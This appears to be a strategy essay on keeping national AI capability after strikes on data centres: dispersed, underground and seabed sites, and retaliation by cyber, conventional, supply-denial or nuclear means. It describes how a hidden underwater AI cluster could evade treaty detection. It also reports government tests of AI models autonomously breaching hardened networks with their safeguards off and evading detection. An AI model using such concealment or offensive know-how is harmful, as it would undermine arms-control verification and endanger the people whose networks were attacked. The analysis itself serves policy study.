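Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain damaged the buildings and cut off the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. An attacker does not need to reach the servers to shut down a data centre, because the chillers and generators usually stand outdoors. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Winter-Levy as saying that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline.

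AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with their own power, cooling and networks. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to carry on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the strikes stopped two of the three Emirati zones and one in Bahrain. An enemy can choose to hit two zones at once, which rarely happens by accident.

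AWS's computing, storage and database services failed in the region. Services that depended on them also failed, including those of the ride-hailing company Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and several of the largest Emirati banks.

Repairs took far longer than the first reports suggested. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 March that Amazon warned only of a "prolonged" recovery. In April, the loss of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. At the end of that month, Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, The Wall Street Journal counted more than 130 services still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored in each.

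On 15 September AWS gave up on some customer data. It could not recover anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Customers who moved abroad did much better. EnterpriseAM, a business news service and AWS customer, reported within days that Careem, Alaan, Hubpay and others were working again as companies switched to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM moved its own website and restored the missing data by hand from its office computers. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down. AWS advised customers using its Bahrain data centres to move elsewhere after the first zone failed in March, and Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at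 some Mideast data centers* reports that most had moved before the second failed in April.

Preparation made a similar difference in Ukraine. On 23 September a Russian strike destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the web-hosting company MiroHost. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Scientific American article by Stokel-Walker republished in Ukrainian, reports that only about one customer in 20 was affected. MiroHost had already reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Its employees survived because they were in a shelter elsewhere.

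To recover, all these companies needed a copy of their data outside the damaged site and spare machines belonging to someone else. The owner of an AI model can easily keep a copy elsewhere, but finding enough spare machines to run it at scale is much harder. A bank's app needs a modest number of ordinary servers, while a million instances of a large model would need specialised chips drawing hundreds of megawatts, and other customers are probably already using those chips. The machines these companies moved to were also outside the war, whereas a major power trying to disarm a rival might attack the backup sites too.

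### Many small sites and friendly countries

The Emirates had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. Because of the Iranian attacks, it will now probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to four people familiar with the plans cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Officials are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going ahead as planned.

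Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips, and an attack has a 90% chance of destroying any one site. If all the chips are in one place, there is a 90% chance of losing them all. If the owner spreads them over 100 sites of 1,000 chips each, the average number of surviving chips is still 10,000, but there is about a 98% chance that at least five sites survive. Five sites would have 5,000 chips, enough to run more than 15,000 instances. The attacker would also have to find 100 buildings that each draw only 1.5 megawatts.

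However, the sites may share a weakness, such as relying on the same electricity grid or on one control program that a hacker could disable everywhere at once. Small sites are also more expensive to guard and staff.

A government can increase its reserves by requisitioning chips from businesses. Suppose its leading AI developer uses 10% of the country's chips, and an attack destroys 80% of the national total. The remaining 20% would still be twice as many chips as the developer used before the attack. These chips might be of different types and spread across many places, which would make training much harder but have little effect on running separate instances.

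If a state places chips in friendly countries, an attacker must widen the war to destroy them. RUSI points to Ukraine, which kept expanding its digital public services while under Russian attack, and to Estonia's "data embassy", which holds copies of government data abroad. But the host government may withdraw permission under pressure, or copy the model's weights. RUSI also asks whether host governments are prepared for other countries to depend on foreign-owned data centres on their territory.

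An enemy could cut the submarine cables that link a distant site to its users. Seventeen cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, as Kahn notes. But a satellite link could carry the text written by 50,000 instances, which comes to only about 50 megabits a second if each writes 30 tokens a second. Work with images, video or large databases would need far more bandwidth.

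An attacker may also struggle to tell which data centres run a rival's AI. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using the data centres it hit. Cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs, and they can move it between sites. A model running among thousands of commercial jobs would be hard to single out, although an attacker determined to stop it might bomb every site it could find.

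### Underground, disguised and underwater sites

The Emirates may put their most sensitive facilities underground or inside mountains. Companies in the United States, China and Europe already use old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers as data centres. Rock protects the chips from drones, but the power lines, cooling equipment and entrances remain exposed. Iran's missile tunnels had a similar weakness.

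Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could break a treaty limiting AI development by hiding an AI data centre on the seabed. The site therefore had to be powerful enough to train a very large model. They assumed it would have 100,000 H100s or the equivalent and need 150 to 200 megawatts.

Power and cooling would be manageable for the imagined underwater cluster. Existing submarine cables carry several times as much electricity as it would need, and seawater removes heat cheaply. Microsoft tested a sealed capsule with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and less than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The capsule was filled with dry nitrogen, which prevents corrosion, and had no staff inside who could knock cables loose. But it drew only 240 kilowatts and contained no AI chips. The cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares,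 each drawing 2 megawatts. No submerged capsule has verifiably used that much power.

Maintenance is the main obstacle to training AI models in capsules on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a network part and plugging it back in, or by wiping dust from an optical fibre. They would have to raise a seabed capsule before they could do either. A government could install many spare parts and connections instead, but Teague and colleagues expect severe delays to training even then.

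A working cluster would be hard to detect:

- Its heat would probably not show. At the depth of about 35 metres where companies have put existing capsules, even a gentle current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the warming of the surface below 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. In still water, the surface might warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so the owner would have to avoid lakes and sheltered bays.
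- Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz. A floating microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away, usually inside the owner's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds, so a searcher would probably need an underwater drone with sonar to confirm what it had heard.
- Neither cameras nor radar on satellites could detect it directly.

Building an undersea cluster would be much harder to conceal. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables the cluster needs. Most carry transponders, and satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. The capsules would also have to come from shipyards that can make pressure hulls. After construction, repair ships would keep returning to the same place.

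Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could build a cluster at sea if it cared more about secrecy than cost, but that it would be more likely to build underground or to disguise data centres as ordinary industrial buildings. Both alternatives are much easier to maintain, and ordinary lorries can deliver chips to a building that looks like a factory. These sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but Teague and colleagues think this disadvantage is probably smaller than the difficulty of hiding construction at sea.

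A wartime reserve that only runs finished models depends much less on constant maintenance than a secret underwater training site does, because a broken server stops only the instances on it. Twelve 2-megawatt capsules could run 50,000 instances for months while the number of working servers slowly fell. Unlike a missile submarine, such a reserve could not move, and it would stop if an attacker cut its cable or destroyed its power supply on shore. The explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 showed that saboteurs can reach the seabed and that it is hard to prove who they were.

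### Training and running models across distant sites

Dispersed chips are much less useful for training, because ordinary training keeps them synchronised. After each step, every group of chips shares its proposed changes to the weights with the others. For a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, those changes total about a terabyte. If each step takes ten seconds of computation and two sites share a link of 100 gigabits a second, the chips would then wait 80 seconds for the transfer.

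Developers can reduce the waiting by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before combining the results, as in DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023. In tests on small language models, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual and produced an equally good model. If the two sites above shared results every 500 steps, they would train for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 80, losing less than 2% of their time. But if an attack reduced their link to 1 gigabit a second, each transfer would take more than two hours, and they would spend over 60% of their time waiting.

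In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters over the internet, using machines in several countries. In 2025 it used a similar network to improve a model with 32 billion parameters through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines because most of the work is running the model to produce attempts. Both models were far smaller than one with a trillion parameters, and no enemy was trying to cut the connections.

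An owner without enough chips in one place could also split a single model across several sites and pass each token from one to the next. Signals in optical fibre travel 1,000 kilometres in about 5 milliseconds, so four sites that far apart could still generate up to 50 tokens a second for each instance. But all four sites would have to survive for the model to keep running. If each had a 70% chance of surviving, the chance that all four did would be only 24%. If each site instead held a complete copy of the model and enough chips to run it, the chance that at least one survived would be 99%.

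### A reserve to run models and a reserve to train them

At the rates used above, a protected reserve of 16,000 chips that runs 50,000 instances would cost at least $1.2 billion. A reserve of 100,000 chips that can also train new models would cost $7.5 billion to $10 billion, not counting the expense of hiding or hardening it. The larger reserve would need six to eight times as much power and much more maintenance.

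A fairly small team can probably keep a finished model running, and a state could station two such teams in different places. Training a better model takes researchers as well as technicians, and an attack might kill them, scatter them or persuade them to leave the country. Mint's *Decoded* lists the loss of skilled engineers among the obstacles to Russian AI development.

Even a training reserve falls behind quickly. In September 2024, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records was Colossus 1, with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s. By late May 2026, the largest had the equivalent of 760,000. The record has therefore doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a reserve that matches the world's largest site today would have less than a third of the largest site's computing power in a year.

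A frozen model keeps its abilities but falls behind a rival's models as they improve. How fast it falls behind depends on the measure of ability. The table shows how far ahead the rival would be on a measure that doubles every 4, 7 or 12 months. The middle column matches the growth in the largest data centres' computing power, though doubling computing power does not double a model's ability.

| Time since the attack | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
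|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times | 4 times |

The old model would remain as useful as on the day of the attack for work that does not involve competing with the rival, such as planning supplies or repairing the electricity grid. In a direct contest, it could lose most of its value within months, for instance if the rival's newer models had already found and repaired every software flaw that the old one could discover. A reserve that only runs models is therefore probably worth most in the first year after the attack. Before an attack, its owner can keep the stored copy up to date by replacing it whenever a better model is ready. Afterwards, the owner can use some of the surviving chips to make modest improvements.

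The owner may not have to rely on the reserve for long if it can still get chips. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it, but the supply of new chips and buildings continues as planned. The country would return to its old level in about 11 months, though without the attack it would have had nearly twice that much by then. To prevent this recovery, the attacker would have to keep bombing new data centres or destroy the factories that make the chips.

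A country that cannot easily buy chips is much worse off. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. According to Mint, the sites housed three supercomputers built with Nvidia's A100, the predecessor to the H100. Western restrictions make even these older chips hard for Russia to replace, though Mint describes the long-term effect on Russian AI as uncertain.

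## Whether the survivor could strike back

If a state still had 16,000 chips and a copy of its AI model after an attack, it could run about 50,000 instances of the model. Whether this deterred anyone would depend on how the state could retaliate, with or without its AI. It might launch cyberattacks, strike with drones and conventional missiles, ban exports that the attacker needs or, if it has nuclear weapons, use them.

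### Cyberattack

AI that survived a first strike could help most directly with a cyberattack, which works at any distance and needs no missiles. *The Promises and Perils of a Minimum Cyber Deterrence Posture* argues that cyberspace gives digitally advanced small and middle powers a strategic weapon historically beyond their reach.

The record of cyberattacks so far is less impressive. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) finds that they have affected battles only when the attacker was much stronger than its victim and used them to support other forces. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukrainian communications and energy in 2022 were limited, and Ukraine recovered quickly. The US Defense Department conceded in its 2023 cyber strategy that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used alone do little to deter.

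One reason is that an attacker can lose access. A missile can stay in a silo for decades, but a cyberattack depends on a way into a particular network. The network's owner may close it by updating software, replacing a machine or changing passwords, without ever knowing an intruder was there.

A government can still hold such access for years if it keeps renewing it. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, about a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group they call Volt Typhoon. They reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had been inside some networks for at least five years. It took little of the information spies usually want, and the agencies had high confidence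 that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment. But it had to keep returning to the same victims for new login details, which it probably stole three times in four years from one organisation and twice in nine months from another.

In a fact sheet the following month, CISA (2024) assessed that the group wanted to be ready to disrupt or destroy infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. That could mean retaliation or a first strike, and the victim cannot tell which from the intrusion alone. It may not even be sure the intruder is preparing an attack. CISA (2025) warned of other Chinese hackers who were also seeking long-term access to networks, but to feed a global espionage system.

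The size of a reserve of this kind depends on how quickly hackers break into new networks and how long they keep their access. If they get into 40 important networks a year and keep their access for five years on average, they have access to about 200 at any time. If the defenders' AI cut the average to three months, the hackers would have access to about 10. An attack that destroyed 90% of the chips used for the hacking might then reduce new break-ins to four a year and the reserve to about one network.

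### Showing a cyber capability without losing it

A rival can close off any access it learns about. A proposal published in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, is for a state to reveal a single method and keep the rest secret. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that the problem is exaggerated, because hackers go on exploiting flaws for years after they become known. They can do this to ordinary companies that are slow to install updates, but a government about to attack another state would have a strong reason to make its most important companies install them quickly.

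Volt Typhoon may have worked as a threat even though China never announced it. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks about the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took the remarks as a warning over Taiwan. By then CISA had told every American utility what to look for, and neither government could be sure how much of China's access remained.

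Bahrami and colleagues think AI could solve this problem. If a state's AI could find new weaknesses faster than its rival closed them, the state could reveal one method and still have others. The AI could also monitor each target and adapt when something changed. But the AI would need data centres to keep finding new methods, and the attacker would have destroyed them. A survivor might have to rely on the access it already had and whatever a small reserve of chips could add.

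### Uncertain and reversible effects

A cyberattack can fail if the attacker misses a small change. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that speed, intensity and control work against one another, so hackers who hurry or aim for more damage are more likely to lose control of the result. In 2017 Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and disrupted companies in Russia itself.

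Most victims also recover. In October 2021 a cyberattack disabled about 80% of Iran's 4,300 petrol stations, and in December 2023 another disabled about 70%. Bahrami and colleagues attribute both to Israel and call the later one the cyber equivalent of a second-strike capability, because Iran had had two years to protect its stations. The comparison is misleading because a second-strike capability has to withstand an attack on itself, and nobody had destroyed the hackers' computers between the two attacks. Drivers could also fill up again within days.

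Some cyberattacks do permanent damage. In June 2025, during Israel's air campaign, hackers reportedly erased the data of Bank Sepah, which serves Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The next day they took $90 million from an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange and sent it to addresses from which nobody can retrieve it. Both institutions suffered serious losses, but Iran kept firing missiles.

Bahrami and colleagues argue that repeated attacks could be as harmful as bombing if they came faster than the victim could recover. The faster the victim recovers, the more attacks this takes. To keep 100 electricity companies out of action when each needs three days to recover, the survivor would need about 33 successful attacks a day. If AI helped the companies recover in six hours, the survivor would need 400.

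### Britain's tests on simulated networks

AI might make that many attacks possible. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts, and that it also completed a range built around industrial equipment in three of ten.

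Both of those networks were weakly defended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder network with strong security controls and no deliberately built way in. The two OpenAI models took control of it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI had spent five months designing and building the network and told the public to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

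Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If an H100 chip rents for about $2 an hour, 16,000 of them have a rental value of $768,000 a day, enough to pay for roughly 4,500 such runs. A survivor would probably run out of suitable targets before it ran out of computing power.

The results say much less about real networks, for several reasons:

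- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. A government using its own model could do the same, but one that rented a model from a foreign company could not.
- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI watching for intruders and responding to them.
- It was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, as most organisations do. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons.
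- A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected machines more easily than AISI had intended.
- The goal was to obtain one administrator's credentials. A survivor would still have to turn control of a network into damage that a government could not accept.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the tests do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the private evaluator Irregular, reports a similar result. The model found and exploited serious weaknesses in many targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% for evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evading detection matters for retaliation because a power cannot keep access in reserve if its rival soon discovers it.

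### A rival that closes the holes first

Defenders can use the same models. When AISI tried several of them on its own systems, each found something worth fixing. In a 2025 competition run by the Pentagon's research agency, AI programs found 86% and repaired 68% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code. The detection rate a year earlier was 37%.

Bahrami and colleagues accept that AI helps both sides but expect attackers to benefit more for now. An attacker needs only one way in and can use AI without the approvals and audits that slow down a bank or a water company. But they describe an ordinary attacker. The survivor of a strike on its data centres would have a frozen model, while its rival could search its own networks for weaknesses with a newer model and far more chips. The rival might also have a model much like the survivor's to practise against. According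 to AISI, models with published weights lagged the best ones on cyber tasks by six to ten months in 2025, and the gap has since narrowed.

The rival would probably protect its armed forces and largest companies first. Small utilities, hospitals and local governments would take longer to protect, as they have fewer specialists and older equipment. Cyber retaliation would therefore be mainly a countervalue threat. It could cause widespread disruption among civilians, especially in the first days, but the attacker could reasonably hope that the threat would weaken each week.

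### Drones and conventional missiles

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres showed that a state under heavy bombardment can still put a rival's computing out of action. The weapons are cheap compared with their targets. A simple attack drone costs an estimated $20,000 to $50,000, so 100 of them would cost up to $5 million, which is one ten-thousandth of the cost of a $50 billion data centre.

A threat to retaliate in kind is also credible. A government that bombs the attacker's data centres after losing its own is responding proportionately, and it can do so without attacking a city. An attacker with most of its chips in a few places could lose years of investment, but one that had spread them out beforehand would lose much less. If the survivor had 40 missiles left, the attacker shot down half, and each site took three hits to disable, the survivor could disable six sites.

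Distance is a bigger obstacle. Beijing and Washington are about 11,000 kilometres apart, which is beyond the range of almost all drones and conventional missiles. The survivor could fire cruise missiles from submarines, attack data centres in countries allied with its rival, or smuggle drones close to their targets as Ukraine did. It could also put conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles, but radar cannot show what a missile is carrying, so the rival might think it was under nuclear attack.

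Iran's experience also shows that a country can keep its ability to retaliate and still fail to deter an attack. The United States and Israel knew from Iran's missile attacks in June 2025 what its conventional weapons could do to them, but they attacked Iran again eight months later.

### Denial of supplies

A state may be able to retaliate by refusing to sell. The United States dominates the design of AI chips, Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics.

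The threat of an export ban survives an attack on data centres, because a ban requires little more than a working government and control of the borders. The threat is less secure if the attacker can seize or blockade the source. Bombing the factory or refinery would not help, since the attacker would still lose the supply.

China tried the method in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world. It began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets. The US responded by restricting sales of chip-design software and aircraft engine parts to China, and by early July both governments had eased these measures. In October China announced much broader controls,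 Trump threatened a further 100% tariff, and at the end of the month the two governments agreed to suspend their newest restrictions for a year.

Denying supplies therefore did damage within about seven weeks, and each side could harm the other this way. The damage came quickly partly because factories kept small stocks. Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of a mineral a month and has 600 tonnes in store. If its supplier cuts it off, the store will last six months. If it can also cut its use by 30 tonnes a month and buy another 30 elsewhere, it will draw only 40 tonnes a month from the store, which will then last 15 months.

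Each use of the threat also encourages the victim to prepare for the next. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in an American rare earth producer and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. China cut off rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, and over the following decade Japan reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60%. In January 2026, after Japan's prime minister had said that an attack on Taiwan might involve Japan's forces, China banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses. She refused to withdraw the remark.

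Restrictions on AI chips take longer to do damage, because the chips already installed keep working. If a rival's computing power would otherwise have doubled every year, then two years into a complete ban it would have about as much as it had at the start, which is a quarter of what it would have had without the ban. The rival can also manage with fewer or weaker chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the model behind its January 2025 success on about 2,000 H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American rules. Denying spare parts and maintenance for chipmaking machines might have an effect sooner, since the machines need regular servicing.

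A supplier also can't threaten to cut off something it doesn't sell. The United States already keeps its best AI chips from China, so it can't threaten to withhold them. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the H200, a fairly powerful chip, but Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying it. If the officials want those companies to use Chinese chips instead, they are giving up some computing power now to make China harder to coerce later.

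A shortage two years later may do little to deter an attacker that expects a quick and permanent advantage from destroying a rival's AI. Supply denial would be a stronger deterrent if the attacker expected a long competition and knew it would have to keep buying.

### Nuclear weapons as an answer to a lost data centre

A nuclear-armed state that lost every data centre could still destroy its enemy's cities, because its missiles do not need AI. Its existing second-strike capability therefore protects it from invasion or destruction even if it is far behind in AI, but not from pressure applied in smaller steps.

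Protecting the data centres is much harder. A government that responded to their destruction with a nuclear strike would invite a nuclear strike on its own cities, so it would risk the country over property it could rebuild. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and did not use it after the Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centres. That is modest evidence, because the sites were small and the two countries had been fighting for years.

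As in the earlier example, an attacker that would gain 10 from attacking and lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation is deterred if the chance of retaliation is above 1%. But the attacker with the strongest motive is one that fears its rival is about to dominate it. If it valued stopping the rival's project at 200, the chance would have to be above 20% to deter it. The threat of retaliation is therefore least likely to deter a state's attack to stop a bid for superintelligence, which is the case MAIM is about.

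Governments have tried to keep open the possibility of answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear posture review rejected a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Bahrami and colleagues note that it did so because competitors were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do damage on a strategic scale. The loss of a training run would not be damage on that scale, though a cyberattack that cut off a whole country's power for months might be.

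Schelling suggested that a government could make such threats more believable by creating a small risk of nuclear war instead of promising to start one. It could, for example, move forces closer to the enemy or begin limited conventional strikes. If a nuclear war would do the attacker 1,000 units of harm, a response with a 5% risk of causing one would impose 50 units of expected harm. The defending government would run the same risk, though, so it could not respond this way often.

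The risk may arise without anyone planning it. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment warned that a conventional attack on systems with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses could look like preparation for a nuclear first strike. A data centre that trained commercial models and processed missile warnings would be such a system. Doing both jobs in one place might deter an attack, but would make an accidental nuclear war more likely if deterrence failed.

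### Commitment and accidental retaliation

A state could try to make retaliation more certain by automating it. For example, an AI in a protected reserve might begin a cyberattack as soon as it lost contact with the main data centres. Lonergan points out that handing decisions to AI can make a threat more credible if the other side knows about it, but can also undermine reassurance if nobody can call off the response.

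Data centres also fail by accident, and the failure can look like an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In September 2025, a battery fire in a South Korean government data centre took more than 600 public services offline. Suppose a country has 20 large AI sites, each with one serious accident every ten years, and its automatic retaliation system mistakes one accident in 50 for an attack. The chance of retaliating by mistake would be about 4% in any year and 34% over ten years. If two rivals had such systems, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of them would start a conflict by mistake within ten years.

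Delegating authority to officers is safer than making retaliation automatic, since an officer can at least check for another explanation, such as a fire. Delegation is also less necessary than in nuclear war. Systems such as Perimeter were meant for use after the country's leaders had been killed, but an attack on data centres would probably leave them able to give orders. The case for delegation is stronger if the retaliation would be a cyberattack, because access to the rival's systems may disappear while the leaders deliberate.

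Whether a state can wait to confirm who attacked it depends on how it would retaliate. A state that relies on cyberattack must either act on doubtful evidence or wait while its rival fixes the vulnerabilities it planned to exploit. A state with hidden missiles or control of an essential mineral can spend months investigating and still pose nearly as strong a threat, as can a state with nuclear-armed submarines.

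Announcing a threshold for retaliation might also help. But if a government promised to retaliate for any attack that disabled more than 100 megawatts of computing, a rival could disable 90 megawatts at a time. NATO has avoided this problem by not giving a number. It said in 2021 that a series of cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. But a vague threshold is easier for the victim to back away from. Albania considered asking NATO for help after an Iranian cyberattack on its government in 2022, but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

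A workable policy might base the response on the kind of harm rather than its size. A state could promise conventional retaliation for a physical attack on its data centres, which is easy to recognise, and reserve the right to respond to sabotage after an investigation. Rivals could also agree to warn each other of accidents and let engineers explain them. These arrangements would leave covert sabotage largely unpunished, but they would reduce the danger that an accident, such as a cooling failure, starts a war.

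### Deterrence without a counter-attack

Refusing to trade can add to the deterrent effect of rebuilding quickly, so that the two together deter an attack that neither would deter alone. Suppose an attacker gains 10 units for each year that its victim lacks advanced AI and spends 5 on the attack. If the victim needs 18 months to rebuild, the attacker gains 15, for a net gain of 10. If the victim also refuses to sell the attacker goods worth 4 units a year for three years, the attacker loses another 12, for a net loss of 2.

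In some cases an attack automatically harms the attacker. If the attacker's banks and factories use AI services that run in the victim's data centres, destroying the data centres cuts off those services. The victim does not have to decide to retaliate, so the attacker cannot hope that it will lose its nerve. Lonergan calls this entanglement and lists it among the newer strategies of deterrence. It works poorly between the United States and China, which have spent years reducing their dependence on each other's technology, and better between countries that trade freely in AI and have less reason to attack each other.

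Rebuilding or withholding would do little to deter an attacker that expected a one-year lead to decide the contest. To be deterred, it would have to fear one of the counter-attacks in the table.

| Means | Survives the attack | Reaches the attacker | Does unacceptable damage | Allows time to identify the attacker | Attacker believes it | Attacker knows of it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
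| Existing nuclear weapons | Very probably, if submarines or launchers are dispersed | Yes, with long-range missiles | Yes | Yes | If the country's survival is at stake; hardly for a data centre | Yes |
| Cyberattack | In part; access fades and new access needs chips | Only where there is a way in | Widespread but mostly temporary | Little, because the rival is closing the holes | Fairly easily | Only in general terms |
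| Drones and conventional missiles | Yes, if hidden or dispersed | Neighbours and allies; seldom another continent | To some data centres; seldom to a whole country | Yes | Yes, as an answer in kind | Yes |
| Denial of supplies | Yes, unless the attacker seizes the source | Only if it still needs to buy | Sometimes within weeks, often over years | Yes, and a mistaken ban can be lifted | Yes; governments have done it | Yes |

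## Retaliation when there are many actors

A hidden submarine can deter one enemy, but a country with two enemies must also consider what it would have left for the second after retaliating against the first. The United States already has this problem with Russia and China, and several competing holders of advanced AI would have it too.

### Three nuclear rivals

El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* estimates that Russia has about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700 and China 620. No treaty limits any of these stockpiles. New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, but China added only about 20 in 2025 and would have to build roughly four times as fast to reach that number. In November 2026 the three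 presidents met in Shenzhen and signed a statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to The Straits Times' *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race*, all three countries are still upgrading and expanding their arsenals.

Suppose three states have arsenals of a, b and c, and each wants to match the other two combined. The first needs a = b + c and the second needs b = a + c. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = a + 2c, so c must be zero. Three armed states can therefore never all reach this goal. Russia now has 4,400 warheads, slightly more than the 4,320 that the United States and China have combined. If the United States built up to 5,020 to match Russia and China, Russia would need 5,640, and the United States would then need 6,260.

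The United States, Russia and China can all still have assured retaliation, because it depends on how many weapons survive an attack. In Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*, the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich argues that this also gets harder with three powers. He starts from McNamara's figure of 400 surviving weapons. If China attacked and the United States fired its 400 remaining weapons at China, it would have none left to deter Russia. It would need 800 to survive, which he thinks would arguably mean doubling its force from 1,550 to 3,100.

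That conclusion assumes only about 26% of the force survives. If 60% survived, about 1,330 weapons would be enough. Three states with 1,400 well-protected weapons each could all meet the requirement at the same time. Krepinevich accepts that submarines could carry such a reserve, but points out that they eventually have to return to port.

Two rivals might also attack together. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 50% chance of finding each of eight submarines had a 0.4% chance of finding all eight. If two such attackers searched independently and shared their results, they would have a 75% chance of finding each submarine and a 10% chance of finding all eight. But each would have to trust the other to attack at the agreed minute, since a partner that held back could let its ally suffer the retaliation.

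A state that stays out of a war may gain from it. If China attacked the United States, it would use up weapons it needed to deter Russia, which is a reason for China not to attack. Krepinevich doubts that this would restrain leaders in a crisis, when those who expect an attack compare firing first with being hit first. An American president who expected a Chinese attack would also fear having to face Russia with a damaged force. That fear would be much weaker if most of the American force were at sea, where a Chinese attack would destroy little of it.

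An American build-up aimed at China also alarms Russia, which cannot be sure that the extra warheads are only for China. The Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) says that if the United States kept its approach to planning, the easiest way to expand its deployed arsenal would be to load one to two thousand reserve warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. It predicts that China and Russia would then feel pressure to respond.

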